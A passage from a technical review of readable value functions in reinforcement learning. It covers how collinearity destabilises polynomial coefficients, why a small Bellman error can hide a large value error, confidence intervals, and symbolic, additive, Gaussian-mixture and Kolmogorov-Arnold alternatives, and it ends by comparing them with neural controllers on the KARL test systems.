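Coefficients can also be unstable within one dictionary. Suppose the true value function is 10x², but all the recorded positions lie between 0.9 and 1.1. On that range, x⁴ is close to 2x² − 1, so 5 + 5x⁴ fits nearly as well, even though it has no x² term. The two functions differ by 5(x² − 1)², which is at most 0.22 there, while the true values run from 8.1 to 12.1. Outside that range the functions diverge quickly, and at x = 2 they give 40 and 85.

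Statisticians call this collinearity. When two terms rise and fall together, the data determine their combined effect well but not how to divide it between them. The standard error of a coefficient, which measures how much it would vary between datasets of the same size, grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − R²),

where R² is the share of the term's variance that the other terms can reproduce. With positions spread evenly from −1 to 1, adding x⁴ to a dictionary of 1 and x² makes the standard error of the x² coefficient 3.5 times as large. With positions between 0.9 and 1.1, it becomes about 20 times as large.

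On the uncontrolled fluid-flow cycle, z = 1 and x² + y² = 1, so the duplication is exact. Data from the cycle alone could determine only five combinations of the ten order-2 coefficients and nine combinations of the 35 order-4 coefficients. The random actions in KARL's training data push the state off the cycle and provide the missing information, but states close to the cycle provide little of it.

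Whole variables can replace each other in the same way. Zhang and colleagues use the term concurvity for cases where a sum of curves in other variables can approximate a curve in one variable. In one of their tests, the outcome depended directly on three of seven variables, and one of those three was almost exactly the square of a fourth. A neural additive model had an average error of 0.528 with the correct three variables and 0.539 with the fourth variable in place of its approximate square. Each figure varied by about 0.01 between seeds, so someone choosing by accuracy could easily have picked the wrong variable.

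### Orthogonal terms and penalties

One remedy is to rewrite the dictionary so that its terms are uncorrelated. For positions spread evenly from −1 to 1, x⁴ can give way to

x⁴ − (6/7)x² + 3/35,

which is uncorrelated with x². In a regression with fixed targets, the coefficient on x² is then the same whether or not the dictionary includes this extra term. For the revised version's fluid-flow polynomial it would be 147 instead of 132.62, although the function would be the same. The new term is harder to read than x⁴, and it is only right for one distribution of data. For positions from −3 to 3, the 6/7 becomes 7.7. In SKVI the stability would also be incomplete, because the targets themselves depend on the dictionary.

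The other common remedies are ways to choose among functions that fit about equally well. Besides LASSO, they include ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared coefficients instead of the sum of absolute values, and sequential thresholding, which repeatedly deletes terms with small coefficients and refits the rest.

In the example above, any coefficients a on x² and b on x⁴ with a + 2b = 10 give nearly the right function. Suppose the penalty is too weak to change the overall slope but strong enough to outweigh the small differences in fit.

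| Method | Result | Effect on interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 4 + 2x² + 4x⁴ | Divides the effect between similar terms |
| LASSO | 5 + 5x⁴ | Keeps one term, here the wrong one |
| Thresholding at 3, starting from the ridge result | 5 + 5x⁴ | Depends on which coefficients were small in the first fit |

LASSO selects x⁴ because it changes twice as fast as x² near x = 1 and so needs only half the coefficient. If the user first divides each term by its standard deviation, LASSO barely favors either term, and a little noise can determine which one it selects. With the same scaling, ridge gives about 2.5 + 5x² + 2.5x⁴. LASSO's short formula is easier to read, but a term it omits may still matter.

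Penalties cause another problem in value functions, because each pass of SKVI builds on the last. For the fluid-flow states with x = y = 0, the exact coefficient on z² is 33.8. If a penalty shrinks this coefficient by 1% in each pass, the coefficient settles at about 25, a quarter too low. A user who wants a sparse formula can avoid this by using the penalty only to choose the terms and then running SKVI without it.

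The polynomials in the revised version came from ordinary least squares. Rozwood and colleagues write the value regression with a limit on the overall size of the coefficients, which would act like a ridge penalty if the coefficients reached it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a penalty on the correlation between an additive model's curves. The penalty reduced the correlation, but the curves still depended on each other in nonlinear ways, so each variable's separate effect remained hard to interpret. They recommend giving experts several well-fitting models instead of one.

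### Small Bellman errors and wrong values

A user might hope to settle the choice between two sets of coefficients by comparing their Bellman errors. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show why this can fail even when the policy is fixed and the only task is to predict its value. If Δ is the error in the value of a state and Δ′ the error in the value of the next one, then

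Bellman error = Δ − γ E[Δ′].

As in the earlier trolley example, errors with the same sign mostly cancel. At γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 can correspond to an average value error from about 0.5 to 100.

The cancellation also affects individual coefficients, especially when the state changes little in one step. For the fluid-flow states with x = y = 0, an error of 10 in the coefficient on z², almost a third of its value, produces a Bellman error of only 0.3z².

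Missing data cause a separate problem. Suppose the rolling trolley does nothing, the dictionary is 1 and x², and the only recorded step goes from x = 1 to x = 0.5 at a cost of 1. The Bellman equation for that step is

w₀ + w₂ = 1 + 0.99(w₀ + 0.25w₂).

The correct coefficients, w₀ = 0 and w₂ = 1.329, satisfy the Bellman equation for the first step, but so do the wrong coefficients w₀ = 100 and w₂ = 0, which make the value 100 everywhere. Adding a second step, from 0.5 to 0.25, rules out the wrong pair. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a value function can have zero Bellman error on the data and an arbitrarily large value error if the data omit any situation the policy can reach from a recorded one. Their proof allows any function, whereas a short polynomial has less freedom because changing its value in one state changes it in others.

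They also compared two training methods on simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the Bellman equation to reduce the difference between them. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the next state's value fixed, fits the current value to the resulting target, and then updates the target. In the HalfCheetah task, they measured value error as a share of the average true value.

| Method | Data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
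|---|---|---|---|
| Residual minimisation | From the policy itself | 0.96 | 3% |
| Residual minimisation | From a very noisy version of the policy | 0.09 | 50% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | From the policy itself | 38.96 | 3% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | From a very noisy version of the policy | 144.04 | 25% |

On the noisy data, the method with the far smaller Bellman error had twice the value error. SKVI resembles fitted Q-evaluation because each pass holds the old coefficients fixed while it computes the targets. But SKVI uses the average Bellman error to decide when to stop, and its data come from a random agent, the kind of data on which Bellman error was least informative.

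Bellman error can still be useful. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with value error among functions trained by the same method, when the data came from the policy itself. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a guarantee for values estimated from data, assuming Bellman completeness: applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any function in the class gives another function in the class. For a polynomial, this requires a closed dictionary that also contains the step cost.

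The data must also cover the states that matter. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard measure for linear value functions as

C = φ̄ᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ̄,

where φ̄ contains the average dictionary terms under the policy of interest, and Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. Take the dictionary 1 and x², with data spread evenly from −1 to 1. A policy that stays at x = 0 has C = 2.25, one that stays at x = 1 has C = 6, and one that stays at x = 3 has C = 846. In an ordinary regression, the standard error of a prediction grows with √C, so it would be about 19 times as large at x = 3 as at x = 0. A user can compute C before trusting a polynomial in a new region.

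Most of this theory concerns fixed policies. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that there is much less theory for the case with a maximum over actions. SKVI falls under that case because it looks for the best policy.

### Confidence intervals

For a fixed policy, a program can estimate the coefficients and their uncertainty directly. It chooses w so that the Bellman errors on the recorded steps are uncorrelated with every dictionary term:

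Σₜ φ(xₜ) [ cₜ + γ φ(xₜ₊₁)ᵀw − φ(xₜ)ᵀw ] = 0.

If the dictionary can express the true value function, the bracket averages zero at the correct w, whatever happened earlier in the run. Successive steps therefore don't have to be independent, and a long run can support an interval. The covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients is approximately

A⁻¹ B (A⁻¹)ᵀ / N,

where N is the number of steps, A is the average of φ(xₜ)[φ(xₜ) − γφ(xₜ₊₁)]ᵀ, and B is the average of φφᵀ times the squared bracket. A 95% interval is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Collinear terms make A hard to invert, and so do terms that barely change in one step, so the intervals become wide in the cases described above.

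Statisticians have studied such intervals most closely for dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for a sequence of medical decisions. A typical trial has two stages. An analyst fits a linear action-value function for the second treatment, assumes that each patient will get the better option at that stage, and uses the resulting value as the outcome in a regression for the first treatment. The coefficient on the first treatment shows whether that treatment helps.

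The usual interval can fail because the calculation uses the value of the better second-stage treatment. If the two treatments are coded as −1 and +1, and ψ is the coefficient on the treatment, the better one adds |ψ| to the outcome. When the treatments are equally good, ψ is zero, but its estimate almost never is, and taking the absolute value turns errors in both directions into apparent benefits. In that case, with a standard error of 0.5, the estimated |ψ| averages 0.4.

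This bias can distort the coefficient on the first treatment. Suppose patients who got treatment A first would do equally well on either second treatment, while the others would do clearly better on one of them. The bias then raises the estimated outcomes only for the patients who got A, which makes A look 0.4 better than it is. Adding patients doesn't solve the problem, because the bias and the standard error shrink at the same rate.

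The ordinary bootstrap, which repeats the analysis on patients drawn at random with replacement, fails as well. It treats the estimated ψ as the truth, and the estimate is almost never exactly zero. Statisticians have several repairs:

- The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws fewer patients than the trial had. The extra noise in the smaller samples hides the error in the estimated ψ, so a zero effect behaves like zero again. The analyst has to choose m, and can make it smaller when many patients seem to have no clear best treatment.
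- Thresholding sets small estimated effects to zero before computing the better option's value. This reduces the bias, but can introduce the opposite bias when small effects are real.
- Adaptive intervals first test which patients have a clear best treatment, and allow for the worst case among the rest. They are reliable but can be wide.

SKVI is less exposed to this problem because its softmax policy replaces the sharp minimum over actions with a smooth one, which has no kink where two actions tie. The resulting interval would describe the value function with the entropy term included, and a very small α would in effect bring the kink back. In the fluid-flow system, the total cost is also close to a parabola in u, so there is one clear best action.

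A wrong dictionary is a bigger problem, because an interval only describes variation around the best fit the dictionary allows. An interval that treats order 4 as fixed in advance would also leave out the uncertainty from the tuning search that chose it. In the revised version, Rozwood and colleagues report returns over 25 seeds with 95% bootstrap intervals, but give each coefficient as a single number.

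### Selecting variables with a sparse additive model

*Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, with more state variables than runs or time steps. It estimates the value of a fixed policy from data that another policy produced. For each of two actions, the action-value function is a constant plus one curve per state variable. Each curve is a weighted sum of splines, which are short pieces of polynomial joined smoothly.

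The method treats all the spline coefficients for one variable and action as a group. It looks for the smallest total group size that keeps the correlations between Bellman errors and splines below a set limit, so that the curves of unneeded variables shrink towards zero together. The guarantees assume that:

- only a few variables, d₀ of the total d, affect the policy's value, and their curves are smooth;
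- the data vary enough in every relevant direction after allowing for the discounted next state;
- the influence of early states in a run fades exponentially, if the guarantee is to rely on long runs instead of many runs.

With n runs of T steps and L splines per curve, the error in the value of any state is then, with high probability, at most a constant times

d₀ L log(max(nT, d)) / √(nT).

The total number of variables appears only inside the logarithm, so adding many irrelevant ones has little effect. More runs or longer runs will reduce the error, but longer runs can't make up for situations the data-gathering policy never reaches.

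Zhao and colleagues select the variables whose coefficient groups exceed a threshold. They prove that this retains every relevant variable with high probability if each has a large enough effect. They do not prove that it removes the irrelevant ones, so selection is weak evidence that a variable matters. The threshold in the theorem also depends on the size of the smallest relevant effect, which a user won't normally know.

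The experiments measure the error in the estimated value of one state. They compare the method with an earlier one by Shi and others, which has no sparsity penalty, and with one based on LASSO. The pole-balancing task has 80 variables, of which four are real and the rest are random noise. The true value of the state in this task is 33.50.

| Task | Runs × steps | No penalty | LASSO-based | Sparse additive |
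|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated system, 10 variables | 20 × 20 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Simulated system, 100 variables | 20 × 20 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Simulated system, 100 variables | 50 × 30 | 18.53 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Pole balancing, 80 variables | 80 × 50 | 357.95 | 12.88 | 4.79 |
| Pole balancing, 80 variables | 80 × 70 | 9.93 | 3.46 | 1.36 |

The figures are root-mean-square errors. The sparse method was the most dependable, though not always the best. The error of 18.53 came from a setting with eight splines per curve, 100 variables and two actions, which meant estimating 1,602 coefficients from 1,500 recorded steps.

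The results support the value estimates more than the selection of variables, because Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the procedure kept the right variables. An additive model also has no products of state variables, so it could not represent the xy term that makes the fluid-flow controller respond to x.

### A routine for reporting coefficients

For systems as small as KARL's, repeated fitting is cheap enough to measure most of this uncertainty directly. A user could proceed as follows.

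1. Fix the origin and units of each variable, and choose some reference states, such as the target and several points on the uncontrolled cycle.
2. Refit with at least 20 random seeds on the same data. The spread shows how much the result depends on the random parts of training.
3. Resample whole runs with replacement and repeat both stages of the fit, several hundred times. For the revised fluid-flow polynomial, this means drawing 200 runs from the original 200. Resampling single steps would ignore the similarity between neighbouring steps, and keeping the original tensor would hide its errors. The middle 95% of the results for each coefficient gives an interval.
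4. Repeat the procedure with dictionaries of order 2, 3 and 4 on the same data. If a penalty selects the terms, record how often each term survives.
5. Run the agent from the reference states and compare its average discounted cost with the polynomial. For SKVI, the cost has to include the entropy term. At γ = 0.99, runs of 1,000 steps are long enough, because later costs have weights below 0.00005. This measures value error, which Bellman error can't replace.

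Values and actions may be more stable than the coefficients, so the user should publish them alongside the coefficients and give each number its interval from the resampled runs. If the intervals for two dictionaries don't overlap, the difference comes from the choice of terms, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. The user should then report both results instead of averaging them.

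## What other kinds of readable value function have been learned?

The oldest well-known example is Samuel's checkers program, described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). Samuel gave the program the rules and a list of features that might matter, but not their signs or relative weights. The program learned the weights by playing, partly against a fixed copy of itself, and used the weighted sum of the features to score board positions. It could learn to play better than Samuel within 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

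Samuel described the list of features as redundant and incomplete. Modern dictionaries have the same faults, with some terms nearly duplicating each other and others missing. In a follow-up, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel replaced the polynomial with signature tables and judged them much better. A signature table stores a separate learned value for each combination of a few features. It captures interactions that a plain weighted sum misses, but a feature no longer has a single weight.

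Control engineers kept using polynomials in adaptive dynamic programming, a family of methods in which an actor and a critic learn together, often while the system is running. According to *State Following (StaF) Kernel Functions for Function Approximation* (2015), most implementations used only polynomial terms.

Researchers can check such a critic by choosing a value function and then constructing a control problem that has it as the exact solution. *Output-feedback online optimal control for a class of nonlinear systems* (2019) uses a problem whose optimal cost-to-go is x₁² + x₂², where x₁ is a position and x₂ a velocity. The dictionary is x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂², so the correct coefficients are 1, 0 and 1, and the learned coefficients converged to them. This tests the learning rule but not the choice of terms, because the dictionary already contained the terms needed.

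The same problem shows how much a coefficient can differ from the designer's penalties. The running cost, x₂² + u², does not penalize position, yet x₁² and x₂² have equal coefficients in the value function. Position matters only because the system turns it into velocity. The optimal action is −(cos 2x₁ + 2)x₂, which is zero whenever the velocity is zero, whatever the position.

In recent work on these critics, *Adaptive dynamic programming using Lyapunov function constraints* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions and with suitable learning rates, the actor's and critic's parameters end up within a set distance of their optima.

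### Searching for the terms

In all the polynomial methods, a person chooses the terms, whereas symbolic regression searches for the terms as well as the coefficients. *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues, 2019) used symbolic regression to learn value functions for four control tasks.

Their value function is a weighted sum of features, like KARL's, and least squares sets the weights. But a genetic program builds the features. It changes candidate formulas at random, keeps the ones that fit best, and repeats. The building blocks are addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, cubing and a function called the bent identity,

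t + (√(t² + 1) − 1)/2,

a smooth curve whose slope rises from 1/2 on the far left to 3/2 on the far right. The program can nest these blocks inside one another. The user limits the number of features and the depth of nesting.

The method needs a simulator or another model of the dynamics. For each state xᵢ in a sample, the program tries each action j on a list and records the reward rᵢⱼ and the next state xᵢⱼ. The single pendulum task uses 961 states and 11 actions. These tasks use rewards, so higher values are better.

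Kubalík and colleagues compare three ways to score a candidate V. Each averages a squared error over the sampled states.

| Method | Error for state xᵢ |
|---|---|
| Direct | maxⱼ [ rᵢⱼ + γV(xᵢⱼ) ] − V(xᵢ) |
| Value iteration | maxⱼ [ rᵢⱼ + γV_old(xᵢⱼ) ] − V(xᵢ) |
| Policy iteration | rᵢ* − [ V(xᵢ) − γV(xᵢ*) ] |

The direct method runs a single search for a formula that satisfies the Bellman equation. Each candidate formula appears on both sides of the equation, including inside the maximum, so changing it also changes the target it has to match.

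Value iteration removes this difficulty by computing the targets from the previous round's function, V_old. Each round is then an ordinary regression with fixed targets, as in SKVI. Policy iteration uses V_old only to choose the best action in each state. The reward rᵢ* and next state xᵢ* for that action stay fixed during the round, but the candidate function still appears twice in the error. Once the features are fixed, the error is linear in the weights, so least squares can still find the weights.

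Kubalík and colleagues ran each method 30 times with each of two genetic programs. The table shows how many runs produced a value function with a 100% success rate, always listing the two programs in the same order. For the pendulum, success meant staying near upright for the last two seconds of a five-second simulation.

| Task | State variables | Direct | Policy iteration | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
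| Motor with friction | 1 | 11 and 0 | 22 and 28 | 30 and 30 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 2 | 0 and 0 | 27 and 17 | 28 and 29 |
| Moving a ball with magnets | 2 | 27 and 5 | 30 and 16 | 30 and 4 |
| Double pendulum swing-up | 4 | 0 and 0 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 2 |

These counts are somewhat generous because a run qualifies as a success if any of its 30 to 50 rounds produced a perfect controller. Later rounds were not always better, so the researchers kept the function from every round, tested each one in simulation and selected the best.

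From many positions, the pendulum's motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth first. Value iteration solved this task reliably, and one of the resulting functions also worked on a real pendulum. The double pendulum was much harder. The median run of value iteration succeeded from 54% or 69% of the starting states, depending on the genetic program, which was still better than the numerical baseline's 3 of 13 (23%).

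On a desktop computer, a single run took from a few minutes for the motor to about 24 hours for the double pendulum. Run time grows in proportion to the number of sampled states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables if the states form a regular grid. Kubalík and colleagues expect symbolic regression to scale better than neural networks, but their largest task has four state variables.

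### Low Bellman error, poor control

The same experiments add to the evidence that Bellman error is a poor way to judge a value function. On the double pendulum, the numerical baseline had an error of only 0.000008 but failed from 10 of 13 starting states. The lowest errors from value iteration were much larger, with medians of 3.3 and 5.8, yet its best functions controlled the system far more often.

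The baseline's error is tiny because it has 14,641 parameters, one for each point on a grid, and the researchers measured the error at just as many states. A function with that many parameters can satisfy the equation almost exactly at those states and still be wrong between them, where the pendulum spends most of its time.

On the single pendulum, with the first genetic program, the median of the lowest errors was 0.48 for the direct method and 0.62 for value iteration. But the direct method never produced a working controller, while nearly every run of value iteration did. Kubalík and colleagues point out that the value function has to be very precise in certain regions. An error averaged over all states gives those regions no extra weight.

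### Is a formula with 100 parameters readable?

Kubalík and colleagues print one of the pendulum formulas in full. It has 100 parameters, compared with 961 for the numerical baseline, 3,791 for a small neural network and 122,101 for a deep one. Five of its sixteen terms are

23 − 4.6x₁ − 2√((x₁ − 3.1)² + 1) − 1.7√((3.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 11)² + 1) + 11(0.1x₁ − 1.5)³,

where x₁ is the angle, with upright at π, and x₂ is the angular velocity.

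Two of these terms make sense by themselves. The first square root makes the value highest near x₁ = 3.1, where the pendulum is upright. The second makes it highest along the line 3.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ = 11. When the pendulum is 0.3 radians short of upright, this second term is highest if the pendulum is moving towards upright at 2 radians per second.

The other terms don't mean much separately. At upright, the cubic term has a slope of about +4.6, which cancels the slope of −4.6x₁, a term that seems to favour small angles when read alone. Many of the eleven remaining terms are even harder to interpret. One contains a nested square root, and several multiply powers of the same expressions.

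The formula is also hard to interpret because many of its numbers are rounded to one decimal place, so a printed 0.1 could be as high as 0.15. With this rounding, the cubic term's value at upright could be anywhere between −18 and −12, although the whole function should be zero there. The 11 in the second square root could be 10.5 or 11.5, which moves the best angle at zero velocity by 0.14 radians. The controller had to stay within 0.1 radians of upright to succeed. A reader therefore can't use the printed formula to reproduce the controller or to check whether the function's highest point is at the target. KARL's polynomials, which have two decimals and no nesting, don't have this problem.

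The pendulum is also mirror-symmetric, so tilting left while moving left should have the same value as tilting right while moving right. In a polynomial centered on the upright position, any violation of this symmetry would appear as nonzero odd-order coefficients, but it can't be read from any single number in the symbolic formula.

This function has only two state variables, so a plot is easier to understand than the formula, and Kubalík and colleagues provide one. The formula is still useful because it is smooth, particularly near the target, where the numerical baseline is uneven, and because another program can differentiate it or build it into a larger calculation. But in the task with magnets, a 77-parameter formula was too compact to capture fine details of the surface, so it brought the ball to the target by a worse route than the baseline did.

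Different runs can also produce different formulas. Kubalík and colleagues judge the 30 runs by how well they control the system, not by whether they found the same terms. To learn about the task from the terms, a reader would need to know both.

### One curve at a time

An additive value function consists of curves, which a reader may find easier to understand than a formula. *Nonparametric Additive Value Functions* (Emedom-Nnamdi, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used this form to study recovery from spine surgery.

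The data came from 67 patients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A phone app recorded their location and movement and prompted them daily for a pain score from 0 to 10. The analysis covers up to 60 days after surgery and contains 1,409 daily time steps, an average of 21 per patient. The state includes age, days since surgery, hours at home and distance travelled. In the simpler of two versions, the action is whether the patient walked more steps that day than their own median before surgery. The reward is the negative of the pain score.

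The researchers pick one variable x to examine and write the action-value function as

Q(s, a, x) = g_a(x) + Σⱼ f_{j,a}(sⱼ, x).

The curve g_a shows the effect of x alone under action a. Each surface f_{j,a} shows how x combines with another variable sⱼ. The model leaves out pairs of variables that don't include x.

To find the curve's height at one value of x, say z, the program fits a model to all the recorded steps but gives more weight to those with x close to z. Each of the other variables gets a curve made of splines. If φₜ contains the spline terms for step t and the action taken, φₜ′ the terms for the next state and the action the policy takes there, and K is the weight, the coefficients β satisfy

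Σₜ K(xₜ − z) φₜ [ rₜ + γφₜ′ᵀβ − φₜᵀβ ] = 0,

apart from a penalty that pushes the curves of unneeded variables to zero. Without the weights, this is the condition used earlier for confidence intervals. The program repeats the fit for a grid of values of z and joins the results into a curve.

Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues estimated the curves for two policies. The first describes what the patients did. The researchers obtained the second by repeatedly changing the policy to choose the action with the higher estimated value and refitting the model.

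Under the patients' actual behaviour, walking more than usual was associated with less pain, regardless of age, days since surgery, time at home or distance travelled. The difference was largest in the first days after surgery, which fits the clinical practice of getting patients moving early. Middle-aged patients had the lowest values, meaning the most pain. More hours at home were associated with more pain.

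In one curve, the value did not change with distance travelled up to 150 km a day, then rose. Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues attribute the rise to a few patients who travelled a lot and reported little pain. The median distance was 32 km. There was little data above 150 km, so it would be misleading to read the curve as a reason to recommend very long trips.

Sparse data can also hide effects. The penalty pulls the curves towards zero where there are few observations, so a flat stretch near zero may mean that a variable doesn't matter or that few patients had values in that range. The curves have no error bands to help distinguish the two, and Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues warn against treating the results as significant without them.

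The walking result should also be read with caution. People in less pain probably walk more, so the curve may partly show the effect of pain on walking. The discount factor is 0.5, so pain a week later counts for less than 1%, and the paper's "long-term" values mostly describe the next few days. A higher discount factor made the estimates unstable.

The curve also depends on the policy. In a second version, where the action is the number of steps, the curve for steps rises quickly and then levels off under the patients' actual behaviour, but is almost flat under the improved policy. Anyone who quotes such a curve as the benefit of walking therefore has to state what the patient is assumed to do on later days.

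Each choice of x produces a separate model, so the choice affects the results as well as the display. In simulations, the method beat several neural methods when x was the variable that explained most of the reward. With other choices of x, it performed about as well as the neural methods on 100 episodes of data and worse on 1,000. The sparse additive method of Zhao and colleagues has no such central variable.

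### A few bumps in the state space

Vu and Slavakis (2025), in *Online Reinforcement Learning via Sparse Gaussian Mixture Model Q-Functions*, build the action-value function from bumps. Each bump is a Gaussian, highest at its centre and falling towards zero in every direction:

Q(s, a) = Σₖ ξₖ(a) exp( −(s − mₖ)ᵀ Cₖ⁻¹ (s − mₖ) ).

The centre mₖ gives the bump's location, and the matrix Cₖ gives its width and orientation. The height ξₖ(a) depends on the action and can be negative. For example, a bump near the ground with a large positive height for "fire the main engine" and a negative one for "do nothing" raises the value of braking there and lowers the value of doing nothing. The program learns the centres and shapes along with the heights, whereas a polynomial's terms stay fixed.

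The user doesn't know in advance how many bumps a task needs, so the program starts with too many and removes most of them. It writes each height as a product of three factors, ξ = v₁v₂v₃, and penalises v₁² + v₂² + v₃². For a given height, the minimum of this sum is 3|ξ|^(2/3), reached when the factors are equal in size.

This penalty penalizes small heights more than LASSO does. Reducing a height from 1 to 0.001 makes the LASSO penalty 1,000 times smaller but this one only 100 times smaller, so it still pushes the height to zero. Penalizing |ξ|^(2/3) directly would create a sharp corner at zero, which causes problems for gradient methods, but the penalty on the factors is smooth.

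The main test was a simulated lunar lander, with eight state variables and four actions. In the 2025 paper, the program reduced 500 bumps to 18. Vu and Slavakis (2026), in *Sparse Gaussian-Mixture-Model Q-Functions via Hadamard Overparametrization for Online Reinforcement Learning*, report that the reduced model matched the full one on this task. In their tests on the game Flappy Bird, a full model with 500 bumps did worse than one with 100, and the reduced model did better than both. The results varied widely between runs, and the best penalty for the lander was 500 times as strong as for Flappy Bird.

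Vu and Slavakis argue that a reader can link each remaining bump to a region of the state space. They draw the bumps as ellipses on a map of the lander's position, and the centres lie mostly where the agent spends its time. The connections in a neural network have no such location, even after pruning removes most of them.

The map leaves out a lot, however. Each bump has eight numbers for its centre, 36 for its shape and up to four heights, so 18 bumps have as many as 864 parameters. An ellipse on the map shows only two of the eight variables and omits the lander's speed, its angle and whether its legs touch the ground, so two bumps that overlap on the map may describe a slow and a fast descent. A reader also can't tell from a centre's position whether the region is good or bad, because that depends on the heights of all the bumps that overlap there.

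Far from every centre, this function approaches zero for all actions. That avoids the huge values that a polynomial can produce outside the data, but zero isn't a neutral value in every task. The lander loses 100 points if it crashes, so an unfamiliar state that almost certainly leads to a crash would get a higher value than a familiar one correctly valued at −50. The controller would also have almost no basis for choosing an action in the unfamiliar state.

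The method currently works only with a short list of actions. The computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of state variables, which rules out images. Vu and Slavakis mention early experiments with continuous actions, in which the bumps represent the critic and a separate actor chooses the action.

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

An additive model has trouble with products such as xy. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network solves this by adding up curves more than once. The name comes from a theorem about continuous functions of n variables, which *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as

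f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p) ),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and p from 1 to n. Every φ and Φ is a function of one variable, so the only operation that combines variables is addition. The product xy is a simple example, because

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

The inner curves are straight lines, and the two outer ones are parabolas. Each connection in this kind of network has its own curve, usually a spline, whose shape the program learns, instead of the single weight used in an ordinary neural network. Practical networks can have more layers than the theorem requires.

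If a curve in the network resembles a sine or a parabola, a person can replace it with that formula. Replacing every curve turns the network into one long expression. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) explain in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* why the standard procedure is unreliable. The procedure takes one curve at a time, fits candidate formulas such as a·sin(bx + c) + d, and keeps the closest.

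Several candidate formulas often fit almost equally well. For example, cos x and 1 − x²/2 differ by less than 0.003 between −0.5 and 0.5, but at x = 3 they are −0.99 and −3.5. Changing the random seed can change which formula the procedure picks. Small errors in one curve also change the inputs to the next layer, and the procedure does not account for this.

Sovrano and colleagues instead put each candidate into the network, briefly retrain the whole network, and keep the candidate that gives the lowest overall error before moving on to the next curve. In tests with known physics formulas, this reduced the median error across different settings by up to 99.8% and made the resulting formulas more consistent. The method is slow because it retrains the network for every candidate on every curve. A faster version learns during the original training which candidates look promising.

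These were supervised tasks, where the correct outputs are known. For a value function, the overall error would usually be a Bellman error, which can be small even when the values are wrong. Someone converting a value network would do better to compare the candidates by the returns they produce, though this requires many more simulations.

*KANQAS* (2024) uses a Kolmogorov-Arnold network as the action-value function of an agent that designs quantum circuits. Riehl, El-Baklish and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, use these networks for both the actor and the critic on classic control tasks such as balancing a pole. They reached similar performance with about 40% fewer samples than ordinary networks, although most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. Riehl and colleagues don't turn the critics into formulas.

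In the reviewed work, the readable results come from policies. One group extracted equations from an actor that balances network traffic, and a thesis turned agents for pole balancing and radio networks into short symbolic policies. A formula for the actor directly shows what the agent will do. For values, the readability of these networks is still mostly a possibility. A person could inspect or replace the curves in their critics, but the published studies have used the critics mainly as efficient function approximators.

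### Choosing between the forms

| Form | Fixed in advance | Learned | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | The terms | One coefficient per term | A short formula |
| Symbolic regression | Building blocks and maximum size | The terms and their coefficients | A formula, often long and nested |
| Additive model | Which variables may interact | The shape of each curve or surface | Plots of one or two variables |
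| Gaussian mixture | The initial number of bumps | Centres, shapes and heights | A map of a few regions |
| Kolmogorov-Arnold network | The layers and the type of curve | A curve for each connection | Many small curves, or a formula if someone converts them |

The symbolic value functions also need a model of the dynamics to choose actions, whereas the additive and Gaussian models in these studies score actions directly.

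Individual parameters are harder to interpret when the same function can be written in several ways. A polynomial has only one set of coefficients once the origin and units are fixed. In an additive model, a constant can move from one curve to another, but centring the curves prevents this. If no two Gaussian bumps have the same centre and shape, only their order can change, although broad overlapping bumps can nearly replace each other. Symbolic formulas and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks can write the same function in many more ways. A formula can be nested differently, and doubling an inner curve in a network leaves the output unchanged if the outer curve is adjusted to compensate.

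A reader can still check any of these functions with a program that evaluates it. The reader can compare the values of mirrored states, test whether the target has the best value, and look for values that are impossibly high or low. The rounded pendulum formula isn't accurate enough for these checks, so readers would need the code or more decimal places.

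## How do readable value functions compare with neural ones?

On KARL's small test systems, a polynomial can often replace the value network without lowering the return, as long as neural networks still choose the actions. SKVI, the only fully readable KARL algorithm, usually does worse than the neural ones.

In the first version of their paper, Rozwood and colleagues compared four controllers on the fluid-flow system, with five random seeds each.

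| Algorithm | Source of the values | Source of the actions | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Neural networks | Neural network | −307 |
| SAKC | Polynomial V, neural Q | Neural network | −697 |
| SKVI | Polynomial | Computed from the polynomial | −1529 |
| LQR | Quadratic polynomial | Linear formula | −1610 |

Five seeds are too few for a reliable ranking. On the Lorenz system, a single outlier lowered SAKC's average. The revised version uses 25 seeds, tuned settings for SKVI and SAKC, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

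| System | Results in the revised version |
|---|---|
| Linear system | No statistically detectable difference between the methods |
| Fluid flow | SAKC finishes above SAC, with LQR at the lower end of SAKC's confidence interval and SKVI below LQR |
| Lorenz 1963 | SKVI leads for about 30,000 steps, then falls steeply; SAKC and SAC finish level, above SKVI and LQR |
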